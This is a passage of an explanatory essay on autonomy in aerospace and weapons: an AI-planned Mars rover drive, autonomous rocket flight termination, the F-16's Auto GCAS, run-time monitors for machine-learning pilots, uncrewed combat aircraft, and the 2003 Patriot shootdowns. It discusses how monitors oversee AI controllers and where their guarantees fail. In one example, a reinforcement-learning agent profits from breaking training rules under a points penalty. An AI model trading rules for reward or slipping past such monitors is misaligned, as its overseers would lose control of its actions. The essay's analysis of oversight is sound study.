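According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model used high-resolution orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers also supplied material from their years of driving rovers. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's specialised language.

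A model that reviews its own route may miss the same problems it missed when planning it, so its review is not an independent check. The engineers also ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, which tested more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves.

The review found that the model had not received images taken from the ground of a narrow corridor on the route, which had sand ripples on either side. These images showed the ripples more clearly than those from orbit. The drivers divided that part of the route more finely than the model had. For the drive on 10 December, they also planned the first stretch themselves, using images the rover had taken of the surface ahead.

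The route the rover received included these corrections, so the statement in JPL's article that the AI created a route "without the input of human route planners" may be true of the first draft but not of the whole route. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. NASA's map of the second drive shows the planned and driven paths as separate lines, because the self-driving software still chose its own way inside the permitted zones.

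Anthropic describes the corrections as minor and reports the engineers' estimate that the method would halve planning time. The company has an interest in the result, and two drives are too few to measure the time saved or the rate of serious mistakes. The drives do show that a language model can produce a usable route when experienced drivers check it and the rover watches for obstacles. A poor waypoint would probably have meant some extra planning work for the drivers.

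*LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Toronto, tested a language model as the planner of a simulated spacecraft. A language model is attractive for this role because it already has a great deal of general knowledge, whereas systems such as the Remote Agent depend on a model of the spacecraft that experts have to write by hand. Maranto used the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program to simulate a mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus. One scenario involved basic operations, another involved advanced operations, and a third set a goal that the spacecraft could not achieve.

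The model's planning got worse as the missions became more complex. Better prompts helped, as did a careful choice of how much authority the model had over the craft. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the result probably understates what a current one could do. Maranto also asked how anyone could verify such a craft before launch, and better planning does not answer that question. The Remote Agent's planner could return a plan that broke its flight rules only if the rules or the program contained an error, whereas a language model can write a command that breaks a rule it has just repeated correctly. A separate system, such as a run-time monitor or the small program that Mussot and colleagues propose for satellites, would have to check the model's output.

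### When the map is wrong

On both missions, the machine's judgement depended on things that people had supplied.

| | Fixed on Earth beforehand | Judged on site |
|---|---|---|
| OSIRIS-REx | Landing site, catalogue of terrain features, hazard map, abort threshold | Position and speed, corrections to the burns, likely contact point, whether to continue |
| Perseverance | Destination, waypoints, permitted zones, driving limits | Shape of the ground ahead, path between waypoints, whether any permitted path remains |

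People could change everything in the middle column between attempts. Engineers developed the OSIRIS-REx hazard check, for example, as a software patch after launch. During a descent or a drive, however, the machine had to use these things as they were, and it could apply a sensible rule to an incorrect description of the ground.

In the earlier example, the boulder's edge lay 1 metre from the predicted contact point. If the map shows the boulder a metre too far away, its real edge runs through the contact point. The software still calculates a 0.9 per cent chance of hitting the boulder and the craft still continues, but the real chance is about 50 per cent. The error is in the map, not in the threshold or the arithmetic. A stricter threshold might happen to help in this case, but if the boulder is missing from the map, the software will calculate a chance of zero and no threshold can help.

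If the stored features and the hazard map were both displaced by a metre in the same direction, the error would cancel out, because the craft finds its position from those features. Badly drawn features would not match the camera's pictures, and the software can measure a poor match. *Ground Testing of Digital Terrain Models* (2022) reports that poor laser measurements led to poor matches, and that the shape of the ground was not enough without its variations in brightness. We Report Space says that the craft could break off its descent if the pictures failed to match the maps. During the actual descent, every feature scored well above the minimum. A good match confirms the craft's position, but not that somebody marked every dangerous rock.

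A second instrument might expose some of these mistakes. OSIRIS-REx carried lidar, but its processor could not run lidar and feature tracking at the same time, so the spacecraft descended using only its camera. Getzandanner and colleagues recommend that future missions use both together. But a second measurement of height would not reveal a hazard that neither instrument can detect.

Sand is a hazard of this kind for a rover. In 2009 Spirit drove into soft sand and never got out. Soft sand can lie almost flat, so it can meet tilt and clearance limits even where the wheels will sink. A map that records only the shape of the ground doesn't show how strong it is. Measuring wheel slip gives the rover some protection, but only after it has driven onto the sand. The ripples in December 2025 were a milder case, because the information existed but the planner didn't have it. A simulation would not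 necessarily have found the problem either, because it can test a route only against the terrain it has been given.

The ground on Mars and Bennu changes slowly. Scientists had almost two years to map Bennu, and the boulders they mapped were still in place when the craft descended. A map of where civilians are, however, can go out of date in minutes, and an enemy has reason to make it wrong.

The hazard maps of Bennu that Berry and colleagues describe marked places where OSIRIS-REx might tip over or have trouble backing away, and the team planned to add rocks that could endanger the sampling head. The maps did not cover how firm the ground was, and the mappers were surprised when the craft touched down. KinetX, the company that navigated the mission, reports in *Precision at 200 Million Miles* that the head sank nearly 50 centimetres before the thrusters reversed the descent. The craft got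 away because its departure burn did not depend on the map. Engineers had planned the burn to be strong enough to escape Bennu after the worst contact they could imagine.

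## Rockets that decide when to destroy themselves

Unlike a rover on Mars, a malfunctioning rocket can endanger people. It launches full of fuel, sometimes within reach of a town, and may keep accelerating in the wrong direction if its guidance fails. Launch operators therefore fit it with a flight termination system, which shuts down the engines or breaks the rocket apart with explosives. In autonomous flight termination, an onboard computer triggers the system without human approval.

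The rocket's guidance system has the goal of putting a payload into orbit. A separate flight safety computer only enforces fixed limits, mostly on where the rocket may go. This computer is a run-time monitor, a kind of system that Deep Space 1 lacked when its engine failed to stop.

### What the range safety officer did

Until 2017, a range safety officer on the ground gave the destruct command at Cape Canaveral, according to DSIAC, a US defence information centre. *An Autonomous Flight Safety System* (Bull and Lanzi, 2008) describes the method, which had changed little in half a century. Radars tracked the rocket, and computers at a control centre monitored its progress. If the rocket strayed, the officer used a powerful transmitter to send the command to receivers on board.

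The officer had only seconds to decide whether to destroy a rocket. The journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan reports in *Aerospace America* that a short circuit disabled the guidance computer of a Titan IV about 40 seconds after launch in August 1998, and the range destroyed the rocket five seconds later. A NASA official told him that a person might take three to five seconds to decide, while an onboard computer needs only milliseconds. Mobility Engineering Tech's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* gives the officer 2.5 seconds, because the command also takes time to send, and warns that this can lead to the needless loss of a rocket.

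An officer could also receive bad information. In May 2017, a safety officer in New Zealand destroyed the first Electron rocket at an altitude of 224 kilometres after losing contact with it. Its maker, Rocket Lab, later traced the lost contact to a programming error in equipment on the ground.

Cost was another reason to move the decision on board. Radio commands need a clear line of sight, so a long flight required tracking stations and transmitters along the route, some of them on ships and aircraft. Bull and Lanzi put the average range cost of an Atlas or Delta launch at about $500,000, plus $200,000 for tests. Radars on nearby frequencies had at times blocked the transmitters, so a destruct command would not have got through. Herman explains in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* that by 2017 the Air Force also had ageing equipment and fewer staff for a growing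 number of launches.

### From position to destruct command

The onboard computer must first work out where the rocket is. NASA's prototype, which Bull and Lanzi helped develop, could take positions from several satellite navigation (GPS) receivers and inertial sensors. GPS is accurate, but jamming or the rocket's exhaust can block it. Inertial sensors calculate position from the rocket's movements, so they need no radio signal, but their errors grow with time. The software compares the results and rejects any sensor whose result differs from the main group's.

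The computer then predicts where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. Suppose it is 30 kilometres up, climbing at 500 metres per second and moving horizontally at 1,000 metres per second. On a flat Earth without air, the time until it hits the ground is

t = (v + √(v² + 2gh)) / g = (500 + √(500² + 2 × 9.81 × 30,000)) / 9.81 ≈ 144 seconds

where v is the upward speed, h the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. In that time it travels 1,000 × 144 = 144,000 metres, so it lands about 144 kilometres away.

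A boundary rule checks whether this predicted point lies inside a closed line on a map. Suppose the planned track runs due east over the sea, with a boundary 20 kilometres to either side. A rocket on the track but heading 5 degrees too far north would land 144 × sin 5° ≈ 13 kilometres north of the track, inside the boundary, so the computer does nothing. At 10 degrees it would land 25 kilometres north, outside the boundary, which is grounds for destroying it even though it has barely left the track.

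The same calculation shows why reaction time matters. If a fault accelerates the rocket sideways at 10 metres per second squared, the impact point moves sideways by about 1.4 kilometres every second. In the three to five seconds a person might need to decide, it would move 4 to 7 kilometres.

Real calculations are harder because air slows light fragments more than heavy ones and wind carries the debris. The people who draw the boundary must leave a margin for these effects, errors in the data, and the time the system takes to act.

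NASA's prototype had three other types of rule. A gate rule checks whether the rocket or its impact point has crossed a line, which may itself move during the flight. A threshold rule catches failures such as a stage that doesn't ignite. A "green-time" rule covers missing navigation data. In the example, the impact point of the rocket heading 5 degrees off course is about 7 kilometres from the boundary. If the rocket can turn no faster than the fault above would turn it, the impact point needs about 5 seconds to reach it. If no valid data arrives in that time, the computer destroys the rocket, because a rocket under power has no safe state in which to wait for the data.

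The safety authority at the launch site and the rocket's operator agree on the rules before the flight and load them in a file that people can read. Up to four processors then evaluate the rules separately, and a voting circuit compares the results. If two out of three processors must agree, for example, one faulty processor can't destroy a healthy rocket or prevent the destruction of a dangerous one. The system has its own batteries, so a power failure elsewhere in the rocket doesn't disable it.

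A single bad reading must not destroy the rocket either. A timer counts up while any rule is broken and down while none is. The system arms at one threshold and fires at a higher one. If it fires at 1 second, a false reading that lasts 0.1 seconds won't trigger it, and the timer soon returns to zero. A rocket that repeatedly spends 0.3 seconds outside the limit and 0.1 seconds inside it reaches the threshold after about 1.8 seconds. If the timer instead reset to zero whenever the rocket came back inside, that rocket could keep crossing the limit indefinitely without triggering the system.

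### From test flights to routine use

The earliest systems were simple. Bull and Lanzi mention Russian launchers and the Israeli Arrow missile, which could end their own flights if they exceeded preset limits on attitude or heading. US experts considered such systems adequate only over very remote parts of the ocean.

NASA flew its prototype on a small research rocket in April 2006 without connecting it to any explosives. One processor had correct rules and issued no destruct command. The other had three extra rules that a normal flight would break, including one that required a third stage to ignite on a two-stage rocket, and it issued a destruct command for each. In March 2007 the prototype flew on SpaceX's Falcon 1, again unconnected, and this was the better test because the rocket had an unplanned failure. It did not reach orbit, and both processors issued the destruct command.

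The first US flight to depend on such a system was a Falcon 9 supply mission to the International Space Station, launched on 19 February 2017. 45th Space Wing's *45th SW supports SpaceX’s CRS-10 launch* calls it the first use on either of the Air Force's two main ranges, and Phipps, in *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system’s integration*, explains that earlier units had flown without being relied on. Wayne Monteith, the commander who approved the launch, told O'Callaghan that it was "very tense". By December 2025, Marzolf (2025) was describing these systems as standard equipment in US space launches.

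### What US law requires

Commercial launches in the United States need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since March 2026, one set of rules, Part 450, has covered all of this licensing (FAA, 2026). *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* (eCFR) allows an operator to launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is no more than 0.0001, or one casualty in 10,000 such launches.

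The average can be low even when a rare failure would be disastrous, so a second rule covers the consequences of a failure if it occurs. Suppose a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and would cause 0.05 casualties on average if it did. It adds only 0.00005 to the first figure, which is within the limit. But the operator must still either establish that the vehicle is reliable enough or be able to abort the flight. Because 0.05 is above a threshold of 0.01, the abort system must also have a design reliability of 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that by tests alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Destroying that many rockets is impractical, so much of the evidence comes from analysis and component tests.

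Part 450 does not require a computer to decide when to abort a flight. It sets the same reliability requirement for parts of the system on the ground as for those on the rocket. Launch sites can be stricter, and Mobility Engineering Tech reports that federal ranges would require an autonomous unit from 2025. Whether a person or a computer decides, the system must abort the flight when valid data show that the rocket has broken a safety limit, so a human operator has little discretion.

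### The Starship delay

SpaceX launched the first complete Starship, the most powerful rocket flown up to that time, from Texas on 20 April 2023. It went off course and began to tumble. In its letter closing the investigation, the FAA (2023) wrote that the autonomous system issued a destruct command and that the vehicle broke up "after an unexpected delay". The letter doesn't give the length of the delay, but O'Callaghan puts it at 40 seconds, while Fortune (2023) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said it was nearly a minute. The wreckage fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody.

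The computer seems to have worked as intended. SpaceX stated that all the detonators fired as expected, but the rocket did not break up promptly. Musk said that rupturing the tanks took far too long, that the rocket needed a much longer detonation cord, and that the thicker air lower down had probably helped to break it up. When O'Callaghan wrote that autumn, there was no official public account of exactly what had gone wrong.

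An onboard computer saves the few seconds a person would take to decide, but this delay was about ten times as long. In the earlier example, 40 seconds of sideways thrust would move the impact point roughly 50 kilometres, far beyond the boundary. Part 450 requires operators to allow for the time between when a rule is broken and when the system activates, but they can allow only for a delay they expect. If the same failure had happened just after lift-off, a largely intact rocket might have come down near spectators.

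The FAA (2023) announced that the final report cited multiple root causes and 63 corrective actions. Most of the actions the FAA described dealt with other problems, such as fires, leaks and the launch pad, but they included more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. The licence had covered only one flight, and SpaceX had to show that it had completed the corrective actions before flying again. In September, the company began installing a new termination system on the next Starship. SpaceNews reports that SpaceX also said it had made the system more reliable.

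### Why regulators accept automatic destruction

Regulators can accept that nobody approves the individual destruct command partly because the computer has little to interpret. It compares the rocket's position and speed with lines on a map. People have already judged where others live, which failures are likely and how much risk is tolerable. Range officers also used to follow one vaguer rule, to end a flight that was "obvious[ly] erratic". On the Falcon 1 test, NASA's engineers replaced this judgement with measurable rules, and one of these, a moving gate, detected the failure.

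The legal criteria are also public, and people can test the rules for a particular flight against thousands of simulated trajectories before launch. Part 450 requires a team independent of the developers to test safety-critical software, and no person may approve their own work. According to *European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics*, however, Europe has no clear standard for such systems because each country regulates flights differently.

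A mistaken destruct command on an uncrewed rocket usually destroys only the rocket and its payload, whereas failing to issue a necessary one may kill people. Operators also warn people about areas where debris may fall and clear those areas where necessary. A self-destruct mechanism can similarly limit harm from a malfunctioning weapon, but it doesn't ensure that a working weapon has chosen the right target.

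Destruction isn't always the safer choice, though. In 2011 an unarmed Minuteman missile launched from California headed east over land instead of west over the Pacific. Officers destroyed it but could not confirm whether anybody was underneath. Nobody was hurt. In 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village. A retired US officer told O'Callaghan that the Chinese operators had chosen not to destroy it because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the pad. China reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds.

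US law requires operators to design the limits to avoid an abort that would put the public at greater risk than continued flight. Operators may also stop using flight abort once it would no longer materially reduce the risk at any point in the rest of the flight. In November 2026 the FAA proposed applying that test to each phase of flight separately, so that an operator could switch the abort system off and later back on, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). The proposal is open for comment until 9 December.

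Another proposal would settle a dispute over the limit of 0.01 expected casualties after a rocket goes off course. Some applicants calculate one figure for aborted flights and another for flights that stray too far, but the FAA wants a single average of the two. Suppose nine in ten failures end in an abort, with 0.001 expected casualties, and the tenth strays too far, with 0.08. An average weighted by probability is about 0.009, which passes, but the second figure alone would fail. The limit is equally measurable either way, but people have to decide whether to apply it to each figure or to the average.

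### Rockets with a crew

Rockets that carry people also need flight termination, because they too can endanger towns. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that software for uncrewed rockets is designed to favour destruction when its own parts fail, so one unrecoverable error may destroy the vehicle. For crewed rockets, NASA generally requires that no single fault can destroy the vehicle. Engineers also have to consider whether people should be able to monitor, command or override the system.

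The system may also have to delay the explosion so that the crew can escape, which increases the risk to people on the ground. In the earlier example, each extra second of sideways thrust moves the impact point another 1.4 kilometres. To allow for the delay, the range would have to draw the boundary closer to the planned track, so it would sometimes destroy a rocket that might have recovered.

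## Fighter aircraft that override the pilot to avoid the ground

A rocket's flight safety computer can only end the flight, but software on a fighter aircraft can often save both the aircraft and the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does not intervene until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It then takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Flight tests started in 2009, and the US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in the autumn of 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the research behind it at nearly three decades.

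*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out while turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and the aircraft fell more than 2,700 metres in less than ten seconds. An instructor watching from another aircraft knew what to do but could only radio the unconscious student, and called three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 900 metres above the ground.

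### The last moment for action

The software holds a digital map of terrain heights and repeats a short cycle.

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g immediately.
2. It compares that path with the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path is clear, it does nothing. If the path touches the buffer, it flies the manoeuvre.
4. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

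The software checks the escape path, so it lets a pilot dive steeply at a hillside as long as a pull-up would still work. The F-16 always uses the same manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training. On the F-35, which began to receive the system in 2019, the software first prompts the pilot and takes over only if the pilot does not respond, according to Host in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

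The developers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting the system accepted. "Do no harm" means, for example, that the software stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a part it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. To avoid interfering, it also stays inactive during landings. The software cannot change its safety limit, but the pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low flying, or switch the system off.

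When its data fail, Auto GCAS stops intervening, which is acceptable because there is normally a conscious pilot to fly the aircraft. The rocket's computer, by contrast, destroys the vehicle if it goes too long without valid navigation data.

### Aircraft saved and lost

The highest official count, in the US Air Force Research Laboratory's (AFRL) undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The total may have risen since that was published. An earlier AFRL announcement gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) cites a forecast that the system would save 11 F-16s and nine pilots over the rest of the fleet's life. If AFRL's figures are right, the system has already matched the forecast number of aircraft and exceeded the forecast number of pilots.

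AFRL also states that 75 per cent of F-16 deaths occur when a working aircraft flies into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74 per cent of all F-16 deaths. A dozen saves are too few to confirm the claimed 98 per cent.

Auto GCAS does not protect against a crash during landing, at very low speed, or after the pilot has switched it off. In April 2019 a Japanese F-35A that did not have the system flew into the Pacific at night, and its pilot died. Japanese investigators concluded that the pilot had probably become disoriented. Auto GCAS is designed to prevent this kind of crash.

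A recovery that starts too early is a nuisance, and one that starts when no collision is coming is a false alarm. Either can spoil an attack run or a training exercise. During psychological research on the system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The developers therefore needed to know how long the software should wait to avoid nuisance recoveries. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a recovery that the software starts after that point doesn't count as a nuisance.

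*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* proposes a stricter test, in which at least one control must reach its maximum before the aircraft comes closest to the ground, because a recovery that never needs full control could have started later.

### The safe set and the barrier condition

Auto GCAS is a run-time monitor that oversees a pilot instead of a complex controller. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning. The same arrangement can work with a neural network in the pilot's place. Engineers could then replace the network without verifying the monitor again, as with the small checking program proposed for satellites.

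Engineers need a precise definition of "safe" to build such a monitor. They write the state of the aircraft as x, a list of measured quantities such as height and speed, and choose a function h so that h(x) ≥ 0 whenever the aircraft can still avoid a crash. The states that meet this condition form the safe set.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 150 metres per second over flat ground. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g of net upward acceleration, because gravity cancels 1 g. The height it needs to stop the descent is

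v² / 2a = 150² / (2 × 4 × 9.81) ≈ 287 metres

where v is the rate of descent and a the net upward acceleration. The aircraft also needs a margin. If it takes half a second to respond, it loses another 75 metres, and errors in the map and the measured position might require 50 more. The safety function is then

h(x) = z − v² / 2a − m

where z is the height above the ground and m the margin of 125 metres. At this rate of descent, h reaches zero at a height of 412 metres.

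The function has to include speed as well as height. At 200 metres, the aircraft can no longer avoid a crash because it needs 287 metres to stop descending, but a rule that only required z to be above zero would still count it as safe.

Auto GCAS is a switch, which does nothing until the last moment and then applies the whole recovery. Another kind of monitor, based on a control barrier function, intervenes gradually. It enforces the condition

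dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number chosen by the designer. The condition allows h to fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it nears zero. If h starts at or above zero and the condition always holds, h can never become negative. With α set at 0.5 per second, the monitor would require the following from an aircraft that is still descending at 150 metres per second.

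| Height | h | Fastest permitted fall in h | Net upward pull required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 712 m | 300 m | 150 m/s | none |
| 512 m | 100 m | 50 m/s | 2.7 g |
| 412 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 4 g |

A smoother intervention has to start earlier. With the half-second delay, the aircraft must begin its recovery by 362 metres to avoid the ground. This monitor starts to restrict the pilot below 712 metres, about 2.3 seconds before the aircraft would reach 362 metres, so it would fail the 1.5-second nuisance test. If the designer raises α to 1 per second, the intervention starts at 562 metres, 1.3 seconds before that point, and passes the test, but the recovery is more abrupt.

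### Machine-learning pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that test software can fly. The US defence research agency DARPA announced in April 2024 that machine-learning agents had flown it in close-range mock combat against a human-piloted F-16, starting in September 2023. Developers had trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in a simulator and learns to repeat those that score well. The flights progressed from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to head-on encounters, in which the aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at about 1,900 kilometres per hour.

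Fighter pilots follow training rules in mock combat, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Designers can teach an agent such a rule by deducting points for each breach. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the right penalty is hard to find and doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the rule in operation. If a win earns 50 points and each breach loses 10, an agent that breaks the rule four times and wins still gains 10 points. The penalty therefore makes the rule only a preference, and designers need a monitor to make it a fixed limit.

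Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the agent off. DARPA said they never needed to during the mock combat. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than a full record of every breach, however small. The safety pilots also could not have caught every mistake. If 1,900 kilometres per hour was the aircraft's closing speed, they were just over a second apart at 600 metres. A person would probably need longer than that to notice a wrong turn and correct it.

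In September 2024 another team used the X-62A to test a monitor called Guardrails, this time with a human pilot at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report on 14 test points over five flights. The monitor enforced a floor and a ceiling about 1,200 metres apart, a boundary on the map, and a load of between 0.2 and 4 g. It mixed the pilot's command with a safe backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from the boundary:

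command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The weight λ is close to zero when the aircraft is well inside the limits and rises to one at the edge. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards the boundary while the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it. If λ is 0.9, the pilot's command contributes 4 degrees per second and the backup's contributes 9, so the aircraft rolls away from the boundary at 5 degrees per second.

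The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed inside the boundary and between the floor and ceiling, but it exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g. This happened although the monitor had kept its commands within those limits, because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the simplified model predicted. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot tried to fly below the floor.

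Singletary and colleagues count every test point as a success. The small overshoots did no harm, and a wider margin could have prevented them. But the theory guarantees safety only for the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The flights showed that the real aircraft could break a limit that the model would have stayed within. Singletary also runs a company that sells this kind of safety technology, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

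Other tests have kept people on board. AIAA (2026), the American aerospace engineers' institute, relays a report that AI helped test pilots in an experimental fighter evade a simulated missile. By July 2026 the Air Force was flying six F-16s with autonomy software added to their existing flight systems in its VENOM programme. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) reports that a human pilot commands the take-off and can override the software at any time.

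### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

The US Air Force is also buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to accompany its crewed fighters. The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which began flight tests in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which followed in October. Both companies received production contracts in June 2026. The Air Force wants 500 of these aircraft ready for combat by 2032.

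People give uncrewed fighters goals and leave much of the flying to software. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026), which draws on the software maker's account, reports that one operator on the ground supervised a YFQ-42A for four hours in a February 2026 test. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot sent broad instructions to a YFQ-44A in flight, and its software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The result is hard to judge from outside because the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or any details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

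A YFQ-44A first fired a missile in July 2026, over the Mojave Desert. It launched an inert AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, at a virtual target. The Air Force says that these aircraft will not release weapons autonomously and that a human operator makes every such decision (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*).

According to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*, software searched for the target, locked on to it and calculated an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the software released the missile. The article says the order was required because a US rule forbids autonomous release, but US policy on autonomous weapons does not ban it outright. In the Air Force announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat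 Aircraft program*, a general said that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters", which is compatible with human approval of each shot.

The value of the approval depends on what the operator can check. In a shot beyond visual range, the operator sees a track and a label that software produced from sensor data. Without enough time and a second source of information to check the label, the operator can do little more than accept it. According to the announcement, the operator keeps command "at all times", but jamming can cut the link. If firing always requires approval, the aircraft cannot fire while the link is down, even if that endangers the fighter it accompanies.

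### What a monitor can guarantee

A monitor's guarantee holds only if the aircraft starts inside the safe set, the sensors measure its state correctly, the model predicts its movements well enough, and there is a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can physically perform. Limits can also conflict, so someone has to decide beforehand which takes priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that deal with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft might avoid the ground by crossing a boundary set by another limit.

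Engineers can usually meet these conditions for height and separation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay 30 metres apart. Their positions and speeds are measurable, and the laws of motion determine how quickly the gap can close.

Sensors cannot measure whether a target is civilian, so a designer would have to substitute something they can measure. One option is the distance to hospitals and schools on a map, but, like a rover's keep-out zones, this covers only the places that somebody has marked. Another option, which proposals to build the law of armed conflict into weapons would have to make reliable, is an image classifier that estimates the probability p that a target is civilian. The limit might then be

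h(x) = 0.01 − p

so that the weapon may attack only if the estimate is 1 per cent or less. Suppose the classifier mistakes a bus for an army truck and returns a p of 0.001. Then h is 0.009, which is above zero, and the monitor allows the attack. The monitor has worked correctly, because it checks only the classifier's estimate, and the people on the bus may still die.

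## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board. In both cases the battery's software had labelled the aircraft as an enemy missile. People were watching the screens and had the authority to stop each engagement.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where a small crew sits at radar screens. Its main goal in Iraq was to protect troops and bases from ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft.

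### How a battery decides to fire

The Patriot's radar follows a moving object, and the software labels it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, by comparing its speed, height and direction with stored target profiles. The battery also sends a coded radio question, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted code called Mode 4 and a simpler unencrypted one called Mode 1. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't answer either.

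What happens next depends on the operating mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later studied the 2003 accidents for the Army. In semi-automatic mode a human is in the loop, so the battery holds fire if nobody answers. In automatic mode the human is only on the loop, so the battery fires unless somebody stops it.

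Patriot's engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending the United States against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are much easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each step. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the mode, but it had no effect.

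### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq had begun its descent to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

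The profile was very broad because it was based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The real criteria are not public, but if they covered anything that descended towards the battery at between 200 and 1,000 metres per second and did not answer an IFF query, a fighter returning with a dead transponder could easily fit. The inquiry did not find that the radar had measured the flight path wrongly. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. That would have raised the risk of missing an unfamiliar missile, but the board evidently thought this risk worth taking.

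Neither form of IFF worked. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the aircrew would have needed to know that theirs was broken. The battery could not use Mode 1 either, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

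The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had delayed firing, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". It attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the rules themselves. Its list is more useful for preventing another accident, since transponders will sometimes fail.

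Accounts differ on how much the crew decided. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes the accident to reliance on automatic mode. The difference may have mattered little that night, because the crew would have had only a label and an unanswered query to go on, whether they had to approve the shot or could only veto it.

### The F/A-18

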